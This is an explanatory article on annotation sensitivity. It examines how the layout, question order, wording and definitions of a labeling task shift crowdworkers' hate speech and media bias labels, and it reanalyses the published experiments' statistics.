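# How the design of labeling tasks changes labels and the models trained on them

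## Why a labeling task behaves like a survey

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching judgments to examples so that a machine learning model can learn from them. The example may be a photograph, a social media post or a pair of chatbot answers, and the judgment may be "contains a bicycle", "offensive" or "the left answer is better". Some annotators are doctors or student assistants. Many are crowdworkers, who choose small paid jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific (Beck, *Quality aspects of annotated data*, 2023). Any model that learns from their labels is called a downstream model, and whatever influences the labels also influences that model.

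Labels depend partly on the annotation instrument, which is everything an annotator sees and answers with, including the instructions, definitions, question wording, order, screen layout and response options. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found that the screen layout changed how many tweets people marked as hate speech. They gave the name annotation sensitivity to the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. Survey researchers had already studied the same kind of problem in questionnaires for decades, and most current expectations about labeling instruments come from their work.

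### What the annotator does

A task that asks people to label posts as offensive or not is a web survey, apart from the repetition. As Beck points out, labeling tasks and surveys both give a person a stimulus and a fixed set of responses. The labeler usually reads a page of definitions, looks at a few examples and starts. A post appears with a question and some buttons. She clicks one and the next post appears, until the batch ends or she decides to stop.

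The mental work of labeling is also similar to that of answering a survey. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) borrow a four-step model from survey research, in which people comprehend the question, retrieve relevant information from memory, integrate it into an answer, and map that answer onto the available options. If the post reads "Nice parking, grandpa", the annotator has to settle what "offensive" covers, recall the definition and perhaps some earlier posts, decide how much the sarcasm matters, and convert "a bit rude" into yes or no. She can make a mistake at any step, and she can return to an earlier one because the response options may change how she understands the question.

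Labeling differs from a survey in some ways. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, so that researchers can estimate something about a population. Annotators answer the same question about many outside objects, and their answers are used to train a model to predict labels for unlabeled objects. Repetition gives annotators practice that survey respondents never get, but it also means that one badly chosen word can affect every label in the batch. Preference labeling is more like a survey, because annotators give their own opinions when they answer questions such as "which answer is more helpful?", and wording and order affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones.

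### Classic experiments on wording and order

In 1941 Rugg compared asking whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy with asking whether it should forbid them (Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* reproduces both questions). Anyone who wants a ban should answer "no" to "allow" and "yes" to "forbid", but far more people answered "no" to "allow" than "yes" to "forbid". Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more visible. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) cites 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages, all with the same wording effect.

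A subtler change of wording had a smaller effect. In 1974 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a person should "be allowed to speak" against churches and religion, or "be allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 65.8% without the extra words and 71.7% with them. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The gap in the United States was 2.8 percentage points. It was statistically significant in four other countries (Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan), at 3.5 to 8.0 points, and lay between −0.9 and 1.9 points in the remaining six. Silber and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to how highly each one values freedom, but the evidence is weak because their regression has three predictors and only eight countries. Support for the speech was also at least 79% without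 the extra words, which left little room for it to rise.

The order of questions can change answers more than their wording does. Schuman and Presser asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion after a likely serious birth defect, 48.1% did, a fall of 12.6 points in a sample of 293. Answers to the birth defect question were nearly the same in either order. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment with 14 samples from 12 countries. They found a significant fall in 12 of the samples, ranging from 3.4 points in Sweden to 20.8 in one of two German samples. The Japanese sample showed none. Support fell by 10.2 and 5.5 points in the two American samples, and the smaller fall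 was not significant.

Some famous order effects are less dependable. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let in communist reporters, but 73% said so when they were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Silber and colleagues report that when Klein and colleagues retested this effect in 36 samples, it was significant in only 36% of them, although it was clear in the pooled data. This variation matters for labeling because annotator pools are international. Eckman and colleagues note that 22% of the labelers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi. An effect measured on American crowdworkers may not be the same size among annotators from other countries.

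### Why answers move

Survey researchers explain many such effects by satisficing, which means giving a good-enough answer to save effort. Eckman and colleagues collect the evidence. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents do not read every option in a select-all-that-apply list. Respondents also tend to skip instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they know the concept, and they take more shortcuts as a survey gets longer. Some say "yes" whatever the question, or pick the same position in every row of a grid. Others learn that "yes" triggers follow-up questions and start answering "no". An annotator paid to work through a hundred similar screens has much the same reasons to take shortcuts.

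Other mechanisms involve context rather than effort. In a contrast effect, an item looks different by comparison with its neighbor, so a merely nasty post may seem harmless after a violently hateful one. In an assimilation effect, the judgment moves toward the neighbor, as when one unethical politician makes the others seem less ethical. The answers about reporters also moved toward the preceding answer, but the usual explanation for that is a norm of fairness, which people think of only once they have considered both sides. Because contrast and assimilation predict opposite results, one or the other can explain almost any order effect after the fact. A useful theory has to predict which will occur, and Eckman and colleagues list that among the open questions for labeling.

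The order effect in the abortion experiment is real, but its cause is hard to identify and remains unsettled. One explanation is contrast, in which a birth defect seems such a strong reason for an abortion that wanting no more children seems weak by comparison. Another is subtraction, in which respondents assume that the later question excludes the case they have just answered. Against subtraction, Stark and colleagues cite a study in which nobody mentioned birth defects when asked for their reasons. Both explanations require that people find the birth defect a much more compelling reason. But in Denmark, roughly nine in ten respondents accepted each reason when asked about it first, and support for the woman who wants no more children still fell by 9.9 points when her case came later.

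Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. When survey interviewers remind people what they answered last time, people tend to say that the answer still applies. Pre-labeling, where the screen shows a proposed label for the annotator to confirm or correct, creates the same situation. It saves time, but annotators may miss errors in the suggestions.

### The case for borrowing from survey research

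Eckman and colleagues generalize from these findings to argue that surveys and labeling tasks both need answers that reflect what people actually judge, and a group of people whose judgments represent the relevant population. Survey methodology has theories and tested remedies for problems with both, but few machine learning researchers have any training in data collection.

From this they derive predictions about how to design labeling tasks. Questions and instructions should stay at or below an eighth-grade reading level, with definitions inside the question, where annotators will see them. Separate yes/no questions should give better labels than a select-all list, though they may encourage annotators to answer yes automatically. Examples in the instructions may lead annotators to neglect cases the examples leave out. A "don't know" button could let annotators avoid the effort of choosing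 a label, but in the one experiment they cite, fewer than 3% of annotators used it and the distribution of labels did not change.

On the second need, they warn of selection bias, which arises when the people who take labeling work are also more or less likely to give a certain label. In their example, a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more eager than others to label photographs of possible violations, and quicker to see one.

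Their remedies include interviews to test the wording, records of the time spent on each screen, prompts to slow down, items with known answers, and statistical weights to adjust for the make-up of the annotator pool. They also recommend showing items in random order, which stops one sequence from affecting every annotator in the same way but doesn't remove order effects. Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item. Above all, they want researchers to publish the labeling instrument. In a later talk, Eckman (2025) also recommends adequate pay.

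Much of this is argument by analogy, and the position paper presents its predictions as hypotheses. Its authors knew of no research on the reading level of labeling prompts. Their main evidence that an instrument changes a downstream model was a hate speech experiment by Kern and colleagues, two of whom, Eckman and Kreuter, also wrote the position paper. The analogy may extend beyond people, since the paper predicts that LLM annotators (language models that label data) will reproduce many human response biases.

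### A label as a measurement

Survey statisticians write an answer as a true value plus an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, do the same for labels and split the error into parts. For annotator i, item j and occasion t:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true value of the item and βⱼ is its difficulty, which misleads even careful people. The term ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency. For example, someone without medical knowledge may keep rejecting the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The last term, σᵢⱼₜ, is situational noise, such as tiredness or distraction, which varies from one occasion to the next. For yes/no labels, the sum is a hidden propensity, which a link function turns into a probability. Where people can reasonably disagree, as with toxicity, Chew and colleagues add δᵢⱼ, the annotator's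 own reading of the item, to the true value.

They tested the model on 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. When error was defined as departure from the consensus, it varied most between items (standard deviation 0.74), then between annotators (0.30) and occasions (0.22). When error was defined as an annotator later rejecting their own explanation, it varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four people are very few for estimating how much annotators differ. The "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label, so the 0.22 is a poor measure of fatigue.

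The model has no term for the instrument, and Chew and colleagues leave task and order effects to future work. The following extension is this reference's addition and not part of their model. Let τₖ be the shift that version k of the instrument produces:

Yᵢⱼₖₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + τₖ + σᵢⱼₖₜ

Collecting more labels does not reveal a shift caused by the task's design. Suppose annotators rate the offensiveness of a post from 0 to 100. The post's true value is 50, its difficulty is zero, and version A of the task lowers every rating by 6 points. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15. With 25 independent ratings, the average will be near 44, with a standard error of 3. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.15, but the average is still about 6 points too low. The researcher cannot tell from these ratings whether the true value is 50 with a shift of −6 or 44 with no shift. If version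 B averages 49, the 5-point difference shows that the task's design affects the ratings, but the researcher still needs an outside standard to determine which version is closer to the truth.

With yes/no labels and a logistic link, the same shift changes the probability of a "yes" most for borderline items. A shift of 0.5 on the log-odds scale raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. An instrument may also affect some items or annotators more than others, which a single τₖ cannot represent.

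### How to read an experiment on labels

To estimate the difference between two versions of the instrument, researchers randomly assign annotators to conditions that each use one version. The average ρᵢ then differs between conditions only by chance. If every condition also covers the same items, μⱼ and βⱼ cancel out of the comparison. Kern and colleagues did both and checked that the groups had similar demographics. Random assignment does not make crowdworkers representative of anyone else, and it is less effective at keeping the groups comparable if one version causes more people to quit. The simplest outcome to compare is the label share, which is the percentage of items that receive a given label. Differences in label share are reported in percentage points.

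Many studies also report agreement between annotators. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. If two annotators each call 10% of posts hateful, and do so independently, they will agree on 82% of posts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also handles missing labels. For all three, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. None of them detects τₖ, because an instrument can shift all its annotators' labels in the same way, leaving them in perfect agreement.

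Labels also come in clusters. Fifty labels from one strict annotator carry less information than fifty labels from fifty people. The design effect is the factor by which the variance of an estimate exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size, and for clusters of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of labels per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Take 9,000 labels per condition, 50 from each annotator, and assume an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 9,000 labels are worth about 2,600 independent ones. A difference between label shares of 30% and 28% would be about 3.0 standard errors if all labels were independent, which is comfortably significant. With the clustering it is 1.6, which by the usual standard is not. An experiment that ignores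 clustering can therefore report an instrument effect that its data do not support. Labels of the same item form clusters as well, though much of that variation cancels when both conditions use the same items.

In much of the work on chatbots the downstream model is a reward model: a model trained on human judgments to score outputs or behavior, which developers then use to train or select another model. In a common arrangement annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the reward model's scores r until the difference between them predicts the choices, usually through

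P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a labeling task raised the judged quality of both answers equally, the difference between their judged quality would stay the same, and so would the reward model. A task that favors the answer on the left, or the longer answer, would change that difference. If the reward model can detect the favored feature, such as length, it can learn to reward that feature.

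## Experiments on screen layout and question order

Most of the direct evidence that screen layout changes labels comes from two experiments by largely the same research team. Both recruited annotators in the United States through Prolific and asked them which tweets, from a set published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017, contained hate speech and which contained offensive language. The experiments differ mainly in how they divided those two questions between screens.

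### Three ways to ask about twenty tweets

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment. The same team's conference slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describe the design. Each of the 1,007 annotators labeled the same 20 tweets using one of three versions of the task.

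The first version used a single screen, where the annotator chose the category that fitted best: hate speech, offensive language or neither. The second version began with "Does this tweet contain hate speech?" and continued to a question about offensive language only if the answer was no. The third began with offensive language and continued to hate speech only if the answer was yes. Each version came with and without a "don't know" option, which made six conditions. In his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) calls the value of that option unclear.

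Kern and colleagues give the label shares for the three versions. The last column is the remainder after subtracting those shares from the total, and covers "neither" and any "don't know" answers.

| Version | Hate speech (%) | Offensive language (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3 | 40.0 | 18.7 |
| Hate speech first | 46.6 | 35.4 | 18.0 |
| Offensive language first | 39.3 | 33.8 | 26.9 |

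The offensive language column must cover only tweets labeled offensive but not hateful. In the third version, annotators could reach the hate speech question only after labeling a tweet offensive, yet the hate speech share is larger than the offensive language share.

When the question about offensive language came first (the last row), both shares were lower than in either of the other versions, and the remainder was 8 to 9 percentage points higher. Kern and colleagues describe this row as the converse of the one above it, but the share of offensive tweets did not rise.

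Annotators may have been saving effort. When the hate speech question came first, "yes" finished the tweet and "no" led to another question, and annotators answered "yes" more often than they chose hate speech on the single screen. When the offensive language question came first, "no" finished the tweet, and more tweets ended up with no label. Survey respondents similarly learn to avoid follow-up questions. This interpretation is this report's own, and the data cannot confirm it because changing the question order also changed which answer finished the tweet. Separating these effects would require an experiment that asked both questions regardless of the first answer.

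Chance is unlikely to explain the differences. If the three groups were about equal in size, each version received roughly 6,700 labels. If all the labels were also independent, the 7.3-point gap in hate speech between the two-question versions is 8.6 standard errors. According to the slides by Eckman and colleagues, annotators accounted for 3% of the variability in the labels. With 20 labels per annotator, that gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.03 = 1.57, which reduces the gap to 6.8 standard errors. A more serious weakness is that 20 tweets are too few to tell whether the gap would be similar for other tweets.

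In the same experiment, annotators called a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones, the direction expected from a contrast effect. Beck's dissertation reports that people in this experiment whose first language was not English labeled significantly fewer tweets as hateful, although all the annotators lived in the United States.

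### Five layouts for the same tweets

In the second experiment, Kern and colleagues did ask both questions every time. Their experiment was also much larger, with 3,000 tweets and 917 recruited annotators, who labeled them in November and December 2022.

Kern and colleagues deliberately chose the 3,000 tweets from the Davidson corpus to include different levels of disagreement among the three people who had already labeled each one. Those annotators had not been unanimous on about 64% of the tweets. Since labels on borderline tweets are the easiest to shift, the experiment probably shows larger effects than a random sample would. The label shares also can't be used to estimate how much hate speech there was on Twitter.

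Every annotator began with the same tutorial. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward a group, or that aims to insult or humiliate its members. It also warned that context matters. A tweet asking why nobody boycotted the "racist" Redskins, for example, counted as offensive but not hateful, because the writer was objecting to the football team's name. The annotator could reopen the definitions at any time. She then worked through up to 50 tweets in one of five conditions:

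- Condition A: the tweet appeared once, above three options. She could select hate speech, offensive language or both, or say that neither applied.
- Condition B: one screen showed the tweet and asked whether it contained hate speech. The next showed the same tweet and asked whether it contained offensive language. Then a new tweet appeared.
- Condition C: the same as B, with the offensive language question first.
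- Condition D: she answered the hate speech question for all of her tweets, and then went through the same tweets again to answer the offensive language question.
- Condition E: the same as D, with the offensive language pass first.

Condition A therefore took at most 50 screens, and the other conditions took up to 100. Annotators earned a fixed hourly wage, paid on completion, so the longer versions did not lower their hourly pay. Kern and colleagues collected three labels per tweet in each condition. They lost 100 tweet annotations because data from two annotators were corrupted, which left 44,900.

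An ambiguity in the tutorial affects how the results should be read. The tutorial defined offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", so no single piece of language could be both. But it also said that some tweets contain both, and gave an example. An annotator who has just called a tweet hateful could therefore reasonably answer the offensive language question either way, and her answer may depend on the layout. She may treat the two options as alternatives when they are side by side on one screen, but say yes to anything foul when the question "does this contain offensive language?" appears on a separate screen.

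### The label shares

| Condition | Layout | Annotators | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen | 184 | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 183 | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 182 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| D | Two passes, hate speech first | 179 | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| E | Two passes, offensive language first | 189 | 59.0 | 31.8 |
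| Standard deviation across conditions (points) | | | 3.31 | 2.70 |

The label share's range across the five conditions is 7.4 percentage points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech. We calculated the standard deviations ourselves, dividing by four rather than five because we treated the conditions as a sample of possible layouts. They describe how much the label share typically varied among these designs. The five layouts were chosen for their contrasts and are not a random sample of what developers use, so another set could easily give a larger or smaller figure.

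Some of this spread would exist even if the screens made no difference, because each condition had different annotators. If annotators account for 3% of the variance, as in the 2022 experiment, then with 50 labels per annotator the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.03 = 2.47, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for either label. The observed standard deviations are more than three times as large. The spread would stop being significant at the 5% level only if annotators accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance for hate speech labels, or a third for offensive language labels. The evidence that layout affected the labels is therefore strong, even without the individual tests that Kern and colleagues report.

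### Checking the printed t-values

The individual tests are harder to accept. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant in samples of this size. Kern and colleagues report two t-values, 5.93 for the share of hate speech in B against C and −10.23 for the share of offensive language in D against E. They state that all their tests account for the clustering of tweets within annotators.

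The printed label shares give much smaller values. What follows is this reference's arithmetic. For B and C, the hate speech shares are 29.6% of 9,000 labels and 28.2% of 8,950. If every label were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.296 × 0.704 / 9,000 + 0.282 × 0.718 / 8,950) = 0.0068

or 0.68 points. The difference is 1.4 points, so t is about 2.1. The same calculation for offensive language in D and E gives a difference of 4.6 points, a standard error of 0.74 and a t-value of about 6.2, ignoring the sign.

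Clustering by annotator should reduce both values. With the design effect of 2.47, they fall to about 1.3 and 4.0. If annotators account for 5% of the variance instead of 3%, they fall to 1.1 and 3.4. In both cases, the difference between D and E remains significant, but the difference between B and C does not.

The one legitimate way to get a larger t-value than the simple formula gives is to compare labels tweet by tweet. Both conditions cover the same tweets, so this comparison can remove the variation between tweets, which is part of the standard error above. But it would raise the t-value from 2.1 to 5.93 only if tweets accounted for about 88% of the variance in hate speech labels. Annotators would then have agreed almost perfectly about which tweets were hateful, and they did not. If tweets account for a more realistic 30% of the variance and annotators for 5%, the comparison gives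 a t-value of about 1.2, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which annotators happened to be in each condition.

A single slip, such as counting every label several times, doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because it would inflate both t-values by the same factor. The printed values are 2.9 and 1.6 times the simple ones. The appendix describes the sampling, the model training and the annotators' instructions, but gives no formula or standard errors for these tests. The public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, identifies each label's annotator and tweet, so anyone can rerun the tests. Until someone publishes the result, the claim that asking about hate speech second lowers its share in B and C remains unproven.

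### Which changes mattered

The five conditions allow several comparisons in which only one feature of the layout changes. The table below gives each difference and, in brackets, its size in standard errors if annotators account for 3% of the variance. A positive number means the first condition had the higher share.

| Comparison | What changes | Offensive language (points) | Hate speech (points) |
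|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | Separate screens instead of one | +7.2 (6.2) | +2.8 (2.7) |
| B minus C | Order of the two questions for each tweet | +0.3 (0.3) | +1.4 (1.3) |
| D minus E | Order of the two passes | −4.6 (4.0) | +1.7 (1.5) |
| D minus B | Two passes instead of alternating, hate speech first | −4.4 (3.8) | +3.9 (3.6) |
| E minus C | Two passes instead of alternating, offensive language first | +0.5 (0.4) | +3.6 (3.4) |

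Splitting the questions between two screens made the largest difference. Condition A, the single screen, produced the lowest share of both labels, although in 2022 the single screen had produced the highest share of offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that most people use this layout because it needs the fewest clicks. They offer two explanations for its low shares. Annotators may have satisficed by selecting only one option when both applied, which would reduce offensive language the most because the hate speech button came first. Or seeing both categories together may have made annotators think too hard about the difference between them, which psychologists call distinction bias. The ambiguous definition would also lower the share of offensive language in A, because annotators who thought they had to choose between the categories would not tick it for hateful tweets, but this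 would not explain why the share of hate speech was also lower.

The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a sixth condition, identical to A but with the buttons in reverse order. Annotators should choose offensive language more often in that condition if the first button has an advantage, but the order should matter little if they are comparing the categories too closely.

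In the 2023 experiment, the order of the two questions had hardly any detectable effect when they came one after the other. This comparison is the most similar to classic survey experiments on question order. The gap in hate speech labels was 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points in the 2022 experiment, where the first answer decided whether a second question appeared. The 2023 experiment always included both questions, so its smaller gap is consistent with the idea that annotators in 2022 were avoiding follow-ups. But the two experiments also used different tweets and answer options, which may explain some of the difference.

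Order did matter when annotators made two full passes through the tweets. Those who judged offensive language in the first pass labeled 59.0% of tweets as offensive, compared with 54.4% for those who judged it in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue and boredom may have lowered the quality of the second pass. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, a set of slides on the same study, Eckman, Kern and colleagues also suggest motivated misreporting (giving a false answer to shorten a task). That seems less likely here, because annotators saw both questions for every tweet, so a false "no" didn't reduce the number of screens.

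Fatigue does not explain the hate speech labels very well either. In Condition E, annotators judged hate speech in the second pass, after up to 50 screens of other work. If tired people apply labels less often, the share of hate speech labels should be low, but it was 31.8%, higher than in Conditions B and C, where annotators answered the hate speech question from the first tweet.

The hate speech shares do follow another pattern, rising as the two questions were placed further apart. They were 26.8% when both questions shared a screen, 28.2% and 29.6% when the questions were on neighboring screens, and 31.8% and 33.5% when they were in separate passes. People may reserve "hate speech" for the worst cases when a milder category is in view, and use it more freely when it is the only label they have been thinking about for the last 50 tweets, which would be distinction bias extending across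 screens. This pattern is this reference's observation, made after seeing the results, and the offensive language shares do not follow it. Testing it would require a new experiment with the prediction made in advance, ideally including a condition in which annotators judge hate speech and never hear of the other category.

### Agreement between conditions

Annotators in two conditions can apply a label equally often but to different tweets. To measure agreement between conditions, Kern and colleagues took the majority of the three yes/no labels each tweet received in each condition, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha between these majority labels for each pair of conditions.

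| Pair | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.653 | 0.596 |
| A and C | 0.646 | 0.545 |
| A and D | 0.629 | 0.559 |
| A and E | 0.655 | 0.477 |
| B and C | 0.731 | 0.536 |
| B and D | 0.695 | 0.579 |
| B and E | 0.740 | 0.505 |
| C and D | 0.707 | 0.539 |
| C and E | 0.740 | 0.484 |
| D and E | 0.724 | 0.510 |

These values look low, but they aren't enough to conclude that changing the screen changed the verdict on many tweets, because each condition also had different annotators. Two groups of three people will often reach different verdicts on a borderline tweet even when they see identical screens.

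If 70% of all annotators would call a certain tweet hateful under any layout, a random group of three has a majority for "hateful" 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). Two such groups reach the same verdict only 66% of the time (0.784² + 0.216²), even though the layout has no effect. Since Kern and colleagues chose many tweets that had divided earlier annotators, such chance disagreement must be common in their data. Measuring it would take a second, independent group of three annotators per tweet under the same condition. If two groups that both used layout B agreed at 0.54 on hate speech, the agreement of 0.536 between B and C would not be evidence that question order affects the labels.

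Differences between the pairs are more informative than the overall level of agreement, because chance affects every pair roughly equally. For offensive language, agreement averages 0.65 across the four pairs that include A and 0.72 across the other six. This is consistent with the label shares, where A also differs from the other conditions. For hate speech, agreement averages 0.49 across the pairs that include E and 0.56 across the rest, but E's share of hate speech labels is not unusual, and the reason for its lower agreement is unclear. An unlucky draw of annotators in one condition would lower agreement in all four of its pairs, so these averages rest on less evidence than four independent comparisons would.

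The existing data could still provide a baseline if researchers compared single labels instead of majority verdicts. Each tweet has three labels from the same condition, so it is possible to count how often two annotators with the same layout disagree, and then how often two annotators with different layouts do. Because assignment was random, any extra disagreement between layouts is the effect of the instrument. For a tweet that a proportion p of annotators would label hateful under one layout and q under another, the extra disagreement is

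p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The added disagreement grows with the square of the shift in label probability, so small shifts add very little. A layout that raises the chance of a "hateful" label by 5 percentage points on every tweet adds only a quarter of a point of disagreement, and the share of tweets labeled "hateful" is a far better way to detect the effect. A layout that raises the chance by 30 points on half the tweets and lowers it by 30 on the other half leaves that share unchanged but adds 9 points of disagreement.

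## Experiments on wording, definitions and instructions

In the five-layout experiment, every annotator read the same definitions. When the wording changes too, labels can shift because the question means something different, as with a new definition or scale, or because its form has changed, as when the order of the answer options is reversed. The test is whether an annotator who read everything and never got tired would answer both versions the same way. If she would, any shift among real annotators is an artifact. If not, the meaning has changed, and both sets of labels may be right, each for its own question.

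In the notation introduced earlier, a change of form adds τₖ to the rating, while a change of meaning replaces the true value μⱼ with a different one. An experiment measures only the difference between two sets of labels, which looks the same in either case, so someone has to read both versions and judge which kind of change was made, which can be hard. "Forbid" and "not allow" are logically equivalent, yet Rugg's respondents evidently perceived a difference. Other questions sound alike but differ in meaning, such as whether a post contains an insult (a fact) and whether it breaks a rule against insults (a norm).

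### Opinions and rules

Asking annotators to apply a rule instead of giving their opinion greatly changes what their labels mean. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the rule-based approach prescriptive and the opinion-based one descriptive. To compare the two, they recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, with equal numbers of men and women. Everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, in the same order. The tweets came from the Davidson corpus, and each tweet's three original annotators had split two to one on its label.

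The opinion group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The guidelines group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed criteria and a request to disregard personal feelings. The definition group answered the same question, but had only a short definition of hate speech as content that is abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

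| Group | Raw agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share of the rarer label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9 | 0.20 | 21 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 | 17 |
| Short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 | 20 |

Röttger and colleagues report agreement but not label shares, so the shares in the last column are calculated from raw agreement and kappa. In the opinion group, raw agreement was 0.739 and kappa was 0.20, which gives a chance agreement of (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.674. With two labels, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the rarer label, so p = 0.21. This assumes that raw agreement is an average over pairs of annotators, and that the rarer label was "hateful" in all three groups.

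If so, the guidelines lowered the share of hateful labels by only 3 or 4 points but nearly quadrupled kappa. Annotators who used the guidelines put hateful labels on much the same tweets as one another, while the opinion group's hateful labels were scattered over many tweets. Comparing only label shares would miss most of this effect.

The short definition did not raise agreement, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that high agreement depends on comprehensive guidelines. The comparison is slightly confounded because, according to the printed prompts, only the guidelines group was asked to disregard personal feelings. That request may explain some of the higher agreement, but probably not much, because it gave no criteria for calling a tweet hateful. The result is also more encouraging than survey research would predict, since the criteria were behind a link and survey respondents rarely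 click on definitions. These annotators could hardly have agreed so closely without reading the criteria. Their pay of at least £16 an hour may have encouraged them to do so.

### What annotators bring to the question

Annotators' own associations can influence their labels even when the rules are good. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tried to counter this by drawing annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. According to Röttger and colleagues, such prompts can reduce racial bias in the labels but do not reliably eliminate it.

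Here the question stays the same, but annotators learn more about the tweet. An expression that is an insult in one dialect can be a friendly greeting in another, so learning the dialect gives a careful annotator good reason to change her answer. The change in labels reflects this added information, and the labels given without the prompt are probably less accurate. Telling annotators the author's race is harder to justify, since it may lead them to excuse a tweet because of who wrote it instead of reading it more accurately.

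Instructions can also affect some annotators more than others. In *The sensitivity of annotator bias to task definitions in argument mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) varied the task definition to study how it affects annotator bias. Argument mining means finding claims and the reasons for them in text. If two groups of annotators agree under one definition but disagree under another, the choice of definition affects how much the labels depend on who does the labeling.

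### Three definitions of the same bias

Changing a definition usually changes both its content and its length. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, separated the two in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 354 people in the United States through Prolific, who each read six news articles from a pool of 300. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias.

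Each kind of bias had three definitions. Linguistic bias, for instance, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that manipulates who appears responsible, or demeaning labels. Every definition came in a short version and a long one, which added explanation and examples without changing what was being defined. Each participant saw one definition of each kind of bias and could reopen it on every page. The three definitions differ in meaning, while the two versions of each differ only in form, as far as that is possible when one is longer.

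Ratings of linguistic bias averaged 3.77 for word choice, 3.40 for grammar and 2.97 for demeaning labels. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is 0.80 points, although the paper's table of effects gives 0.84. The largest gap was 0.34 points for gender bias, 0.21 for context bias and 0.19 for political bias. Length made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, where the long versions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50.

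Wessel and colleagues conclude that changing the target of a definition moves ratings and that elaborating the definition does not. The target clearly mattered more for linguistic bias. But length accounted for 0.26 points, which is more than the effect of the target for political or context bias, so their conclusion about elaboration is too strong. Perhaps the extra examples, meant only as illustrations, helped annotators notice more cases.

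The statistical results are robust for linguistic and gender bias and less so for the other two. Each person rated each kind of bias six times under the same definition, so the ratings are clustered by person. The main models account for differences between articles but not between people. Wessel and colleagues argue that differences between people largely can't be separated from the effect of the definition, because nobody saw two definitions of the same bias. However, a different group of about 118 people used each of the three definitions, and their repeated ratings show how much people using the same definition differ.

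Each person gave six ratings, so dividing the printed test statistics by the design effect, 1 + 5 × ICC, roughly corrects them. The ICC (intraclass correlation) here is the share of variance due to differences between people, after allowing for articles. The result for linguistic bias would remain significant even if each person had given the same rating six times. The result for political bias would lose significance if the ICC were above about 17%, and the result for context bias if it were above about 13%. Values that high are quite possible, because some people habitually rate more harshly than others. The ratings are public, and refitting the models with a term for each person would show which results remain significant.

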